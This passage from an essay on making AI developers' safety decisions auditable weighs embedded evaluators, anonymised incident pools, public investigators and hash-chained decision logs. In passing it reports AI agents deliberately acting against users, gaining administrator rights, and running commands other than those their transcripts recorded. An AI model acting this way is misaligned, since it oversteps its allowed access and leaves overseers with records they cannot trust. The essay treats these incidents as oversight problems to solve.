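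Employees also have to know that they may speak. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reported in October that OpenAI had fired three people for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to talk. Evaluators who rely on conversations will learn less from frightened employees. Anthropic's agreement with METR partly addresses this by explicitly permitting staff to share confidential information.

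Gyges objects more basically that METR has too few staff, that it lacks independence, and that Anthropic could withdraw any authority it has. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. An evaluator who eats lunch with the research team for months may also come to share its assumptions. And a company that wants to keep a decision private can discuss it before the evaluator arrives, as members of the Federal Reserve's committee could before their meetings.

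A developer could reduce these problems by automatically sending each log entry to the evaluator as soon as staff write it. The evaluator would not need the power to block decisions. They could record their own opinion of the decision that week, so nobody could later accuse them of hindsight. Staff might be less candid in the log as a result.

### An intermediary or a public investigator

A trusted organisation could also collect records from several developers, remove the names and publish what they have in common, as NASA does with pilots' reports. METR did something similar with evidence about AI agents for its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and read non-public information. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies then approved which of their non-public evidence it could use in public. According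 to The Decoder, the published report documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

For decisions, the main advantage of a pool is its size. In the earlier example, a company with four flagship releases a year needed 52 releases, or 13 years, to find out whether its 5% forecasts should have been 15%. Five such companies would together reach 52 releases in under three years. However, the result would apply only to the group, and one reckless developer could go unnoticed among four careful ones. The intermediary would have to tell each company privately how it compared with the rest.

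Removing names also protects AI developers less than it protects pilots, because there are so few developers. Readers would easily recognize an anonymous entry about a two-week training pause in August 2026 as OpenAI's. The intermediary could publish only patterns, such as how often an objection turned out to be right, but readers would lose the detail that makes a single case instructive. It could also wait until several companies had faced a similar decision and describe those decisions together.

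A voluntary pool would probably attract the more careful developers, and a company could leave after an embarrassing year. A public investigator with legal powers would not have these problems. Two experts quoted by Common Dreams, Arnold and Llerena, said that, as far as they knew, everyone who had examined the July attack had done so with OpenAI's consent. They want a federal body that can compel documents and testimony, examine the systems involved and bring in outside experts such as METR.

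Other proposals are less suited to reconstructing decisions. Public Citizen's open letter, *Congress Must Investigate the OpenAI–Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026), calls for a congressional investigation, which would cover only one incident and leave no permanent staff. Reuters (2026) reported in July that six members of the House of Representatives from both parties had proposed mandatory security audits by government-accredited auditors.

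*The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion article, supports a bill by House members Obernolte and Trahan. Licensed private verifiers would monitor the most powerful models and report at least twice a year to CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards and testing. If a verifier found a product too dangerous to release, a state or federal attorney general could ask a court to block it.

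Auditors and verifiers would mostly judge whether a system is safe enough now. An investigator would ask, for example, why responders let a test continue in June, and would need the power to collect messages, logs and testimony from that day. A verifier who already knew the company could help the investigation because they would know which records to ask for.

Compelled disclosure is the riskiest option for the developer. Its records could end up with prosecutors, litigants or a hostile politician unless the law limits their use, as aviation law limits the use of cockpit recordings. Staff who expected that would write less. A public body could also fail because it was slow or couldn't hire people who understood the technology. The Hugging Face investigators had to hand much of their analysis to AI agents, which made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time.

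### Publishing later, with proof of the date

A developer could promise to publish its log after a delay, once the flaws are repaired and the plans are out of date. The Federal Reserve, for example, waits five years to publish transcripts of its policy meetings. But readers couldn't tell whether the company had rewritten the entries in the meantime. The company can solve this by first publishing a hash commitment in place of the log. This is a short code computed from the text, and it won't match the published log if the entries have been changed.

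The usual method is SHA-256, a public formula that turns any text into a code of 64 characters. The same text always gives the same code, but even the smallest change gives a completely different one. For "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog", the code begins with d7a8fbb3. With a full stop at the end, it begins with ef537f25. Nobody knows a practical way to work back from a code to the text or to find two texts with the same code.

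In the invented release, the product manager wrote entry 41 at 16:45 on 4 May. The entry would go through five steps. The plus signs mean that the software joins the pieces end to end.

1. **Add a random string.** The software generates a long random string, r₄₁, and keeps it secret with the entry.

2. **Compute the entry's code.** *E₄₁ = SHA-256(r₄₁ + text of entry 41)*

3. **Chain it to the previous code.** *C₄₁ = SHA-256(C₄₀ + 41 + E₄₁)*. Because C₄₀ depends on entry 40 and everything before it, a change to any earlier entry would change C₄₁ too.

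4. **Publish on a fixed schedule.** At midnight the company posts the latest chain code, C₄₁, somewhere it can't alter it afterwards.

5. **Reveal.** Two years later the company releases entry 41, r₄₁ and C₄₀. Anyone can repeat the two calculations and check that the result matches the code from 4 May.

The 256-bit random string in front of the text makes it infeasible to guess the entry from its code. Without it, a competitor who knew the standard wording would have to guess only which of three options the company chose, a forecast from 0% to 100% and the minute of the day when it decided. That leaves 3 × 101 × 1,440 = 436,320 possible entries, and an ordinary laptop could compute the codes for all of them within seconds.

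Computing the entry's code separately lets the company reveal one entry while keeping its neighbours secret. To prove that entry 42 belongs to the chain, it can supply the code E₄₃ without the text of entry 43. It could also give each field its own code and random string, then publish the dissent and the forecast while withholding the facts about training.

The schedule matters because a code proves only that the entry existed when the code was published. The midnight code shows that somebody wrote the 10% forecast before the release on the morning of 5 May. If the company published codes once a month, it could have written entry 41 after the deletions and dated it 4 May. It should also publish a code at midnight when there are no new entries. If it published only when it had a new entry, an unexpected code at 3 a.m. would reveal that something had happened.

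| What a reader wants to know | What the codes prove |
|---|---|
| Did the entry exist by the publication date? | Yes |
| Has anyone changed it since? | No change, if the codes match |
| Is it true? | Nothing |
| Has the company revealed every entry in the log? | Gaps are visible if the entries have numbers |
| Did staff log every decision? | Nothing |

If entries weren't numbered, a company could write two on 4 May, one forecasting trouble and one forecasting success, and later reveal whichever looked better. The running number makes this harder. A reader who receives entries 40, 41 and 43 knows to ask for 42, and the company can't renumber them because each number went into the chain code. The company should also publish the total number of entries, because otherwise it could reveal entries up to 43 and withhold 44. A quarterly total would be enough, and would reveal less about individual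 bad nights than a daily one.

The July attack shows how a record could be unaltered and still be false. OpenAI copied the agents' message board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator rights over the system that held it. METR thought it unlikely that they had deleted or edited messages, but couldn't rule it out. Daily codes, stored where the agents couldn't reach them, would have exposed any later change to the messages they covered. But some agents had also found a way to run one command while the transcript recorded another. A code computed from such a transcript would not have revealed that the recorded command was wrong.

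People can write in a decision log that they were 90% sure when they were 60% sure. They can also make the real decision by phone and never log it, which leaves no gap in the entry numbers. An evaluator who was present might notice. An inspector might also notice after taking a random sample of restarts from the system logs and finding one with no entry in the decision log.

The developer gives up little by publishing codes, but doing so reveals that a log exists, and anyone who sues will ask for it. The developer could also refuse to reveal an entry as promised, or lose the random strings, which would leave readers with codes they can't check. It could guard against this by depositing the entries and strings with an intermediary, which would publish them on the agreed date. Outside inspectors could read the deposited entries earlier, check them against the public codes, and learn from a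 decision while the technology was still in use.
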